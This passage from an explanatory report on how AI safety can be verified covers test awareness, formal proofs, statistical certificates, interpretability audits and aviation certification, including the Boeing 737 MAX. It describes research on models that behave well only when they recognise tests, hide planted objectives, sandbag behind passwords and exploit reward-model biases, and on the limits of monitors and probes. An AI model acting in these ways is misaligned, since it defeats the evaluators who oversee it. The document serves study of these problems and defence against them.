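At *d* = 0.9, the 30,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 3,000 would. The inspector could make up for this by running ten times as many tests, but only if they knew *d*. Researchers have measured how often some models recognise particular sets of tests, but those rates may not carry over to a new model or a new kind of test. An average rate over all tests will also understate the problem if dangerous requests look more like tests than ordinary ones do, because the model will more often recognise the tests on which it would otherwise misbehave.

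The formula also assumes that the model's chance of recognising one test doesn't depend on whether it recognises the others. If it has a 10% chance of recognising the whole series, it has at least a 10% chance of passing every test, however badly it behaves in use, so no number of tests could give 95% confidence.

A model that often mistakes real use for a test is less of a problem. If it is equally suspicious in both settings, it misbehaves at the same rate in both, and the bound returns to 3/*n*. The inspector therefore needs tests that the model can't distinguish from real use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) uses game theory to describe such tests. An AI that can't tell the two apart has to behave the same way in both, so misbehaving puts its release at risk. Suppose the evaluator releases the AI only after *n* clean tests, and the AI gains only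 by misbehaving after release. Its best strategy is then to misbehave with probability 1/(*n* + 1), so more tests make even a scheming AI misbehave less often.

Seth and Sankarapu's argument about two models with the same test record corresponds to *d* = 1. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a formal version of this argument in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. He also used ordinary fine-tuning on a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to show that a model's good behaviour can depend on signs of a test. The fine-tuned model complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, and less reliably when the signal was only implicit. Testing can still find violations and measure behaviour under the conditions tested, so Santos-Grueiro does not conclude that it is useless.

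### Proving a network safe

A formal proof covers every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tried. The best-known example for neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its developers had calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table. The table was too large for aircraft computers, so they trained small networks, with 300 neurons each, to reproduce it.

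A neuron in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. If the set of neurons passing on a total is fixed, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, which a computer can check completely. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Guy Katz and colleagues wrote a program, Reluplex, that considers a neuron's two cases separately only when necessary. They used it to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, each a statement about the advice the network gives in some range of situations.

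Katz and colleagues also proved that checking such properties is NP-complete. Nobody knows an efficient method that solves every problem of this type, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof concerns the hardest cases, so some large networks may be easy to check. But Levy and Perl say that exact methods become unworkable in practice beyond a few thousand neurons.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) avoid this limit for two simplified collision-avoidance systems. They divide the possible situations into a grid, run the network on every point and compare its advice with the original table. Wherever the network is wrong, they store the right answer in a small table that the system consults first. The networks alone reproduce at least 97% of the data. For horizontal manoeuvres, the combined system takes up almost a thousand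 times less space than the original. Both combined systems give correct advice at every grid point, but the check does not cover the situations between points.

This method works because the aircraft designers had a complete table of right answers, which no one has for a language model. For example, to prove that a model obeys the rule "never help anyone make a biological weapon", someone would have to define mathematically which texts count as help. The definition would have to cover a textbook paragraph that is harmless to a student but gives someone else the last missing step, as well as answers that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. If the definition is wrong, even a valid proof will not show that the model obeys the rule.

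Littlewood and Strigini raised two similar concerns about proofs of ordinary software. People and programs make mistakes in proofs, and a proof applies to a formal description of a product, which may not match the actual product. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof to powerful AI systems using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic.

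Guaranteed safe AI does not depend on understanding the AI itself. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so an opaque, untrusted system could propose a plan with a proof attached, and a small, well-understood program could check the proof. In this respect, the approach is closer to institutional verification than to full understanding, although people would have to understand the world model and the specification very well.

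Andrew Dickson objects to this programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that a proof concerns symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model linking those symbols to it. He thinks nobody can build a good enough model for the threats that worry people most. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require a very detailed model of its effects on the human body. Dickson doubts that better AI will soon fix this, because much of the missing information must come from measurements rather than reasoning. He adds that proofs about physical equipment hold only while the equipment stays as described, so somebody would have to keep inspecting it.

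Supporters can answer that a world model may include its own uncertainty and make cautious assumptions. That helps when people know roughly what is uncertain, such as the weather a drone might meet, but it protects less against dangers the model leaves out. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest in biology and in anything that depends on how people react, and much weaker in software, where the rules of the programming language already serve as a world model. An AI that writes code could attach a proof that the code never reads memory it should not, and a company could check the proof without trusting the AI. Nobody has a comparable specification for most of the other work that people give frontier models.

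### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some people argue that a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 already settles the matter. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever sends a forbidden command. No method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has such a property, unless every program has it or none does.

Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever send a forbidden command. We could take any program that cannot send the command and add an instruction to send it when the program finishes. We would then know from the checker's answer whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

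The theorem rules out a universal checker that always gives an answer and is always right. People have still proved particular programs safe. An authority could also use a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", and refuse every system the checker doesn't clear. The authority would reject some safe systems but would never approve an unsafe one, provided the specification was right.

Rice's theorem does not apply to a single pass through a language model, because the pass always ends after a fixed number of steps and the input has a maximum length. In principle, someone could test every input, but this would take far too much computation. If the model reads text in fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 fragments. The theorem is more relevant to an agent that can run indefinitely and write to unlimited memory, but a developer can limit both its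 running time and its memory.

### A statistical certificate

Levy and Perl's certificate uses sampling instead of proof and has two stages. In the first, a public authority chooses the highest failure rate it will accept and the range of input variation the system must handle, such as glare on a camera lens. Levy and Perl compare choosing this rate to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate.

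In the second stage, the developer estimates the failure rate with two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. For a braking system that has to recognise pedestrians, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw images of pedestrians at random and keep those that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make many randomly altered copies of each image, within the permitted range.
3. Run the network on each copy, and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
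4. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a standard mathematical transformation and test again.
5. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would cross the confidence threshold that counts as a failure.
6. Average the results over all the images, and add a margin of error using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality.

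The system receives its certificate if the resulting upper bound is no higher than the rate the authority chose. Anyone with the same settings can repeat the test, but it requires the network's confidence scores, which many commercial products don't provide. The procedure discards images that the network gets wrong from the start, so someone has to count those errors separately.

The bell curve lets the method estimate failures too rare to appear in the sample. A thousand altered images can support a claim about a one-in-a-million failure only if the scores follow the curve far beyond the observed range, and a test on a thousand scores cannot confirm that they do.

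For language models, the assumption often fails even within the observed range. When researchers changed single characters in a sentence to imitate typing errors, the scores frequently failed the test for normality, even after the transformation. The method's estimates were still close to the truth. In one case, it estimated that the model handled 94.44% of altered inputs correctly, when the exact figure was 94.61%. But Levy and Perl accept that without normality there is no formal guarantee. An error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

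They suggest that the developer either test every variation, which quickly becomes impractical, or find a related set of variations for which the scores do follow the curve, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. The second option would produce a valid certificate for changes of wording, but it would not cover the typing errors that users would still make.

The braking example also shows how much testing a very low target requires. Levy and Perl set the acceptable rate at one failure per billion hours and note that Hoeffding's inequality gives the sample size in advance, but they do not calculate it or report a measured result. For a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, the inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. Testing a million images a second would take about 73,000 years. The target is also a rate per hour, whereas the procedure gives a rate per image.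 A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the rate per image would have to be far lower than the hourly target.

The certificate is more practical for modest targets. The first stage is useful even without the second, because once an authority has named a failure rate, anyone can calculate whether a feasible number of tests could support it. A target of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, if the model can't distinguish the tests from real use.

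## Experiments on looking inside models

A model that recognises tests can pass any number of them, so researchers also look for faults in its internals. To measure how well this works, they run auditing games, in which one group plants a fault in a model and a second group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

### Anthropic's blind game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game, which they describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). It builds on a real weakness of post-training. Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to score answers in place of human raters, and the model in training can learn to please the scorer instead of the user. Marks and colleagues planted an extreme form of this fault:

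1. They invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate.
2. They trained a model on made-up documents describing these biases.
3. They rewarded the model for exploiting most of the biases, but held a few back.
4. They trained it not to reveal its objective when someone asked.

The finished model also exploited the biases that the researchers had held back. It had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than a list of separate habits.

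Four teams then had three days to investigate the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it. The successful teams searched the training data, examined the model's internals, and tried prompts designed to get around the training in step 4. One such prompt makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which makes it less likely to hide the objective.

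Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as evidence for interpretability, but the losing team lacked both the training data and the weights, so we can't tell from the result which mattered. The data was exceptionally helpful because it contained documents describing the biases that the model exploited. A team that suspected something about reward models could confirm it with a text search. A commercial model's training data is unlikely to describe its faults so plainly.

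### Three tools for reading a network

A linear probe is the simplest tool. It multiplies each activation in one layer by a fixed number and adds up the results. A high total indicates that a concept such as deception is present. To detect deception, researchers fit the numbers to example answers labelled honest or deceptive. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes detected 95–99% of deceptive answers in staged scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

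Even a 1% error rate is a problem when deception is rare. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, a million answers would include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch nearly all of them, but it would also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so 99% of its alarms would be false. The probe may also have learned to detect staging rather than deception if researchers staged all the deceptive examples it was trained on.

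A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labelled examples, to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands or millions. Researchers then look at which texts activate a feature and give it a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". An inspector can read through the active features without deciding beforehand what to look for.

These features have often performed poorly in practice. Seth and Sankarapu cite studies in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on practical tasks, and one in which they did no better than random baselines. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list other known problems, including features that never activate and features that can change when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. People who only want to change a model's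 behaviour often have easier options. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* cites a benchmark on which rewording the prompt or training the model further often worked better than methods based on its internals.

Attribution graphs trace how features lead to an answer. Researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute, then map the strongest influences between features for a single prompt. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used them in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph ran from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model's description of how it added two numbers was very different from the method it had used.

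Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph also covers just one prompt, so even a good one provides far less than a full understanding of the model.

### The 53-point gap

The 53-point gap that Konrad and colleagues cite comes from a clinical experiment in *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The experiment tested a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, on 400 medical cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as anaphylaxis or a dangerous drug interaction. In its written answers, the model recognised 65 of the hazards, or 45%. A probe on the model's activations scored 98.2%, 53 points higher, at distinguishing hazardous from harmless cases, where guessing would score 50%.

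That subtraction exaggerates the problem because the two numbers measure different things. The 45% is the share of hazards the model caught, while the 98.2% is the chance that the probe ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one. The 45% is also too low, because Basu and colleagues used a keyword search to decide whether an answer had raised the alarm, and it missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better search put the figure at 73%.

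The choice of cases may have helped the probe too. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell the doctor's writing from real messages would score about 83%. Some gap between the probe and the model probably still remains, because a score of 98.2% implies the probe could catch at least 88% of the hazards with no more false alarms than the model raised.

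Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing activations while the models were answering. They applied one method to Steerling-8B, a model built around labelled medical concepts, and three to Qwen.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Amplifying sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
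| Shifting activations at one layer towards those of correct answers, strongest setting | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Adding a "truthfulness" direction to the activations, strongest setting | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Suppressing random concepts in Steerling-8B corrected 26 hazards, more than suppressing the relevant ones did. The autoencoder's failure is weaker evidence, because Basu and colleagues had to train their own on only these 400 cases. It activated about 1,455 features at once, so it was not very sparse. The most successful method still left three-quarters of the errors uncorrected.

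They suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that refers suspicious cases to a person. A hospital could do this without being able to explain or repair the model, but it would first have to measure the false alarms on its own patients.

### Do these tools help inspectors?

Later auditing games tested the tools against stronger opponents. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran the game jointly. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the red team prove that the hidden ability existed.

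The inspectors had 160 person-hours to find the two sandbaggers, using transcripts, prompts and probes. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and mislabeling all three other models as sandbaggers. Their probes pointed to a sandbagger, but also responded to harmless quirks that the red team had added to other models. The inspectors had trouble interpreting the probe results and did not know how far to trust them.

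In a second round of 80 person-hours, the inspectors could also train the models. Training on a single worked example of the test task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the other models too, so the inspectors still classified only two of the five correctly, fewer than random guessing would average. But a regulator measuring what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the test task before measuring dangerous abilities. They caution that an ability locked behind a password may be easier to restore than one that a model conceals in pursuit of its own goals.

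In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human inspectors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 versions of an open model, and trained every version not to confess. The agent could chat with the model in every run, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. This is a generous standard, since a real inspector would have to work out which of the ten guesses was correct.

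| What the agent had | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many automatic prompts that make it write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written openings for its answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus answers after shifting its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools worked entirely from outside the model. The five that used its internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%, on average, on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference where the model had learned from sample conversations, and they slightly reduced success where the training against confessing was stronger. One reason is that the agent sometimes had the right evidence but failed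 to interpret it. For example, when a model had learned to cheat on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of such evidence.

All these games use planted faults. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked instead for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma model was explaining some code and, in 26 of 30 attempts, gave the range of numbers a function returned as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The cause was the misleading names of two inputs, "max" and "min". After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

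An AI agent ran experiments like this on thousands of behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues then asked a second AI to read a conversation and predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Sometimes the second AI also had a tool for reading the model's activations, either a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in ordinary sentences. None of these tools improved its predictions. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and after an AI spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

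Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such tools do better in auditing games because a planted fault often shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as a secret word. The cause of a natural mistake is usually already in the prompt, so finding it in the activations adds little. The inspector needs to know which of the many concepts led to the behaviour, and the tools rarely show that. One of the sentence-writing tools explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit did change the behaviour.

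The experiment doesn't show whether the tools can find a hidden objective, which might resemble a planted fault more than a mistake with names. It also didn't test attribution graphs or other methods that trace connections. For everyday errors, though, the cheapest inspection method was also the most informative. That method, editing prompts and rerunning the model, needs only black-box access, and a full investigation cost one or two dollars.

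### When a model suspects a test

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and colleagues, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was somewhat worse than people at telling tests from real use. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats, which is a problem for inspectors because agents can do more harm. But Needham and colleagues asked the models directly whether a transcript came from a test, and a model that can answer this question doesn't necessarily make the distinction while working.

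A method from July 2026 gives some evidence that models do. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words the model has not written. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activations makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand varied texts to separate the model's general tendency to produce a word from that word's role in any one text. The lens then lists the words that best match the activations at a given moment.

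Swapping one word's pattern for another shows that these patterns affect what the model does. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was reading a Spanish passage, the model said that the passage was in French and that the country's old currency was the franc, but it kept writing in Spanish. They conclude that the model uses these patterns in deliberate reasoning, while routine processing happens elsewhere.

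During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" that did not appear in the model's answers. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model sometimes behaved maliciously in ways that the ordinary test had missed. Inspectors can therefore use suppression to lower the chance that a model recognises a test, which is *d* in the formula for evaluation awareness. However, a model that can no longer represent a scenario as fictional may also behave in ways that it never would in real use, so the results need careful interpretation. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model that, like the one in Anthropic's game, had learned to behave in ways that reward models score highly.

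An inspector cannot treat a clean reading as proof that nothing is hidden. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. In its basic form it covers only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. Anthropic invited a commentary from the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, who point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the patterns account for less than 10% of the variation in activations at any layer. A hidden objective could lie in the rest, or take a form that no single word describes.

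### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An inspector or another model can read this text for signs of misconduct without access to the weights. This method works only to the extent that the text reflects what produced the answer. Karvonen and colleagues studied reasoning models and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the written reasoning.

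Models may also reason correctly and then do something else. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested decisions about cancer treatment. In 3.1–9.1% of cases, depending on the model, the reasoning included the correct next step but the final decision left it out. This often happened when guidelines allowed two or three treatments and the model asked for more information instead of choosing one. A careful doctor might sometimes do the same, so not all of these cases are errors. These rates are much smaller than Basu and colleagues' 53-point gap, but that gap was between a model's internals and its output, not between its written reasoning and its decision.

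Written reasoning can also omit a change that matters for safety. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which a probe tracked a model's tendency to refuse a harmful request. The signal fell sharply partway through the reasoning, before the model began its answer, and nothing in the output revealed the drop. In the sandbagging game, the red team trained the models directly to underperform, as a dishonest developer could, so the models could underperform without reasoning about it in writing.

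### What researchers expect

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company a goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. This requires much less than full understanding, since a test can reliably detect a problem even if nobody can explain the mechanism behind it.

Neel Nanda leads the team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argued that neither interpretability nor behavioural testing is likely to detect deception in very capable systems with high reliability. He still considers interpretability useful as one of several layers of defence because it can catch problems that other methods miss.

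Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to the mechanistic programme in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that a large network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, so nobody should expect to compress its behaviour into a short account of its parts. They point to years of work with few practical results, and would rather study broad patterns of activity across many neurons. Linear probes fit that approach fairly well, so theirs is a stronger objection to attribution graphs than to Amodei's goal.

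Supporters of interpretability can reply that some questions can't be answered any other way. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* argues this about alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its makers intended. The argument may well be right about claims that something is absent from a model, but needing the tools doesn't make them any better at supporting those claims.

The experiments so far favour Nanda's position. Probes and the Jacobian lens have detected things that the models' answers did not reveal, but they have also raised false alarms and covered only part of what happens inside the models. Amodei's goal would be hard to verify even if Anthropic met it. Researchers can't call detection reliable without knowing how many problems it missed, and they can count the misses only if they planted the problems or found them by other means.

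### People as readers of explanations

Even a completely accurate explanation helps only if it leads the reader to make better decisions. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with 3,800 people in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some saw a transparent version, which showed how much each feature of the apartment added to the price, while others saw only the model's estimate. The two versions always gave the same estimates. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight.

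People who saw the transparent model with two features were better at predicting its estimates, so in that sense they understood it, but they did not follow them any more closely. The researchers also included unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's estimate was far too high. People who saw the transparent version were worse at noticing and correcting these errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers overloaded them and distracted them from the odd apartment.

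The participants were members of the public, and the model was simple enough to explain completely. Professional inspectors might do better, but their task would be far harder because they would be reading partial explanations of much larger systems. A company can test whether explanations help its reviewers by giving them cases with known errors, some with explanations and some without, and comparing how many errors they catch in each group. Basu and colleagues want regulators to require such evidence before accepting an interpretability tool as oversight.

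## The record of aviation certification

Aviation authorities have approved safety-critical software since the 1980s, and crashes eventually reveal some of what they missed. For the most dangerous functions, the authorities require engineers to be able to account for every line of code and other people to check their work, which are the same two things that people ask of AI.

### How an airliner's software is approved

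Approval starts with the manufacturer's engineers listing the ways each of the aircraft's functions could fail. They judge the worst effect each failure could have on the aircraft and the people aboard. That effect determines how rare the failure must be and the level of rigor with which the company must develop the software. DO-178C, the software standard from 2011, sets objectives for each level.

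| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Objectives | What tests of the code must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 71 | Every condition that affects a decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
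| C | Major: possible injuries, much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | No requirement |

The rates apply to complete systems, including hardware. To meet level A, a company must do more to prevent and find mistakes in its software than the lower levels require. For 30 of the 71 objectives, someone other than the author must check the work. Meeting these objectives does not show that the software fails less than once in a billion hours, which no feasible test could confirm.

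Much of this work is tracing. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that at level A, developers must link each system requirement to software requirements, then to code and tests. They must also be able to trace all code back to a requirement. Code that serves no requirement counts as a defect even if it works correctly.

Coverage rules show whether the tests have exercised the code. Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is on the ground, the engines are at high power and the flaps are up. Level A requires tests showing that each of these three conditions can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough: one in which all three conditions are true, and one for each condition in which only that condition is false. Ten conditions have 1,024 possible combinations, but 11 tests could be enough.

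At level D, the company does not have to trace individual lines of code, so an inspector can treat the program almost as a black box. Aviation authorities require more understanding of the code as the possible harm increases.

### Who checks the work

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to examine every document, and American law has long let it appoint people in industry to act on its behalf. In 2004, Congress's audit office reported that these appointees carried out more than 90% of the FAA's certification work. Large manufacturers now run whole units of authorised staff, who are paid by the manufacturer but represent the FAA when they approve a design. John Downer, a sociologist who studies technological risk, has argued that regulators in this position end up judging the engineers instead of the machine.

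Checking continues after approval. Airlines must report certain faults, and the FAA can order repairs to every aircraft of a type or ground them all. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, investigates accidents. It cannot make rules, but it can publicly criticise the FAA as well as the manufacturer.

### Downer's argument

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), Downer argues that tests and calculations cannot establish the reliability that authorities claim for airliners. He extends Butler and Finelli's point about software to whole aircraft. Every test also depends on judgements about which differences between the test and real flight matter. For example, engineers who fire dead birds into an engine must decide how many birds to use, and their weight and speed. If they overlook an important difference, the engine can pass the test and later fail in flight, even though nobody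 was careless. Downer calls a crash caused this way a rational accident.

His best-known example is Aloha Airlines flight 243. In 1988, a large section of the roof of a Boeing 737 tore off in flight, killing a flight attendant. Boeing had designed the skin so that a growing crack would stop at a reinforcing strip and open a small flap, releasing the pressure safely. Its engineers had not foreseen that many tiny cracks along a row of rivets could join up.

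Downer attributes the safety of airliners to their history. Designers change them slowly and reuse what has worked over millions of hours. Large fleets expose rare faults, investigators find the causes, and manufacturers correct them. Today's aircraft are reliable partly because earlier ones crashed. Nuclear reactors, he argues, lack this advantage because there are too few of them and meltdowns are too harmful to be a way of learning.

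The Boeing 787's battery failures support his view. The plane used a new kind of lithium-ion battery, which Boeing had estimated would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. Two of these batteries failed in January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more failures by then would have been about 1 in 20,000.

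Airline service can reveal flaws that testing misses. In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched nose-down without a command from the pilots, injuring more than 100 people, because its flight computers mishandled a rare pattern of false sensor readings. Australian investigators found that the flaw had never had this effect before in over 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. Airbus then rewrote the program.

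### The case for certification

Defenders of certification can point to the Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995 as Boeing's first airliner with computer-controlled flight surfaces. No passenger died in a 777 crash until 2013. If aircraft were safe only because designs change slowly and engineers learn from past crashes, such a large change should have caused fatal crashes early on. Downer could reply that Airbus airliners had used similar controls since 1988, and that Boeing kept much else the same.

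The computer scientist John Rushby has defended the software standard while conceding that nobody knows exactly why it works. He and others, including Littlewood and Strigini, suggest treating certification as evidence that a program may contain no serious fault at all. Let *p* be the probability that it contains none, and *q* the hourly failure rate if it does contain one. The probability of *n* hours without a failure is then

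*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as the fleet flies more, but the total never falls below *p*. If *p* is 0.99, the fleet has at least a 99% chance of completing its working life without such a failure, however many hours it flies. Reading and tracing the code can support this claim directly, while years of testing would add little evidence for it.

This is a good argument for understanding, but nobody has measured *p* for level A software. Still, the overall record is impressive. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of fatal airline accidents within one to two orders of magnitude of the one-in-a-billion target. Accidents have many causes besides software, so we can't tell from this figure how much the standard contributes.

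Certification and experience probably address different mistakes. Careful development removes the ordinary ones, and a large fleet reveals those that nobody thought to look for. An AI company that replaces its model every few months benefits less from experience. A limitation of the formula that is more important here is that it defines a program without faults as one that meets its requirements, and the requirements can be wrong.

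### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It put larger engines further forward on an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967. When the nose was high, the engine housings produced extra lift, and the control column became easier to pull as the aircraft approached a stall, although the rules require it to become harder. To fix this, Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

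The first design of MCAS could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees, and acted only if the aircraft was both at a steep angle to the airflow and under unusually high acceleration. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to slower flight, removed the acceleration condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The software relied on one of the aircraft's two angle sensors, although a system of the same name that Boeing had fitted to a military tanker compared two. If a pilot countered MCAS, it could act again five seconds later.

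The hazard analysis should have exposed the danger. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", assuming pilots would recognise and correct it within about four seconds. That rating allowed MCAS to depend on a single sensor. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The analysis also failed to consider how pilots would cope with the other alarms a faulty sensor sets off.

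Boeing did not send the FAA an updated safety assessment describing the more powerful MCAS. Some FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found that key certification engineers did not, nor did the group that set pilot training. Boeing's chief technical pilot asked this group to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and it agreed. Boeing had a financial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator sessions. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. A jury later acquitted the chief technical pilot, the only person prosecutors charged.

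Delegation made such gaps easier to miss. At first, the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, while the FAA office overseeing them had a few dozen staff. In an internal 2016 survey, 39% of the members who responded reported undue pressure.

On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Nobody had told the pilots that MCAS existed. The day before, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft and survived by cutting power to the motor that moves the tail.

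The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure for cutting power to the motor that moves the tail. In December 2018, its own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Its pilots had cut the power, but at high speed they could not move the tail by hand. Most other countries grounded the MAX before the United States did.

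MCAS did what its requirements specified, and Boeing's engineers could explain each step of it. Understanding the software was not enough, because Boeing had misjudged how pilots would respond, and the people who could have challenged that judgement lacked the information to do so. The crashes were not rational accidents in Downer's sense, because Boeing had evidence against its assumption. They also complicate his case for slow change, because the FAA reviewed the MAX as a modification of a design with a long history, which helped a new and dangerous part escape full scrutiny.

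Tracing also failed on the MAX. Its displays were supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. After deliveries began in 2017, Boeing discovered that the warning worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, and planned to wait until 2020 to fix it.

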